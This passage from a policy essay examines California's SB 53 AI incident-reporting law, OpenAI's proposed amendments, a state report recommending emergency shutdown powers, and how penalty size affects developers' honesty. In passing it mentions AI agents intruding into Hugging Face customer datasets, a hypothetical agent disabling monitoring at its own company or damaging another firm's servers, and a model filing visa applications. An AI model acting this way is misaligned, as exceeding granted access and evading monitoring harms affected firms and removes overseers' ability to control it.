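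On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. According to Constantin, it was the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law. None of its proposals would raise the $1 million cap on penalties.

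The duty to monitor is the part of the proposal that would most improve reporting, because a company could no longer avoid its duties by failing to look for incidents. The definition would cover the intrusion at Hugging Face, where agents reached customer datasets. It would not clearly cover an agent that disabled monitoring inside its own company, or one that damaged another firm's servers without reaching confidential data. A narrow definition limits trivial notices, but this one leaves out some of the incidents that outsiders are least likely to discover.

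California's government proposed much broader changes. Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, September 2026) led to a Government Operations Agency report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. The report's advisers included the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. It recommends wider incident reporting, state safety standards for all AI companies, and independent testing during training, development and deployment. It would also let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

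The Governor of California's official summary, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), does not mention any change to SB 53's fines. Independent testing could still reduce false reports, because the tester would have its own copy of the results. State standards would also stop companies from weakening their safety promises to avoid breaking them.

The shutdown power could make lying more attractive, though. SB 53 does not let the state stop a release because of a bad test result, so an honest report does the developer limited harm. Suppose half of the $40 billion developer's revenue comes from one model, and an honest report carries a 1% chance of a month's shutdown. At the earlier 40% margin, that month would cost about $670 million in profit. Hiding the result would save the company an expected $6.7 million, more than twice what all three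 states together can charge for a first violation. A cap on self-improvement raises a similar problem, since the state would probably depend on developers to say how much of the work their models do.

California could limit this effect by using the power only as a last resort. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. A developer that reports an incident and shuts the model down itself would then have little reason to fear it. The legislature would have to write that condition clearly into the law, because a company deciding whether to report won't rely on a press release.

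The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). In Britain, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also lists mandatory incident reporting and a "power to stop" among the gaps in regulation.

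### The case for modest penalties

The best argument for modest penalties is that SB 53 exists mainly to gather evidence for better rules later, and a government that can't see inside a laboratory needs the company's cooperation more than its money. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ziosi and others, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in policies that don't work, while those that wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

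That idea comes from Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned around the time he vetoed SB 1047. They also want policy to recognize companies with leading safety practices. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

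The events of 2026 strengthen this argument. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion although California did not consider it reportable. Anthropic told the government about its model's visa applications, and Hoefer argues that a shared factual record of this kind makes AI harms easier to deal with. A company that expects each disclosure to bring a large fine will ask its lawyers for the least it can legally disclose, and the state would lose information that it would not have known to request.

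A strict safety system can include leniency for people who report their mistakes, as aviation's does. Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

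This supports leniency for honest mistakes and for companies that come forward, but not a low maximum penalty for deliberate lies, which corrupt the evidence the law is meant to gather. Lies can also hurt honest competitors, who may have to delay a release after reporting a bad result while a company that hides one releases on time. A high maximum would pose little risk to honest developers if the law reserved it for statements the company knew were false.

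California could revive the penalty scale based on knowledge and danger that it dropped from SB 53 in 2025. The new version could keep the $1 million cap for careless errors and ordinary delays, set a cap of 1% of turnover for deliberate falsehoods, and guarantee lower penalties for companies that correct their reports before anyone asks. The attorney general would then have to prove what the company knew before seeking the higher penalty. That is difficult without a signed certificate, the original test logs or an employee willing to testify.
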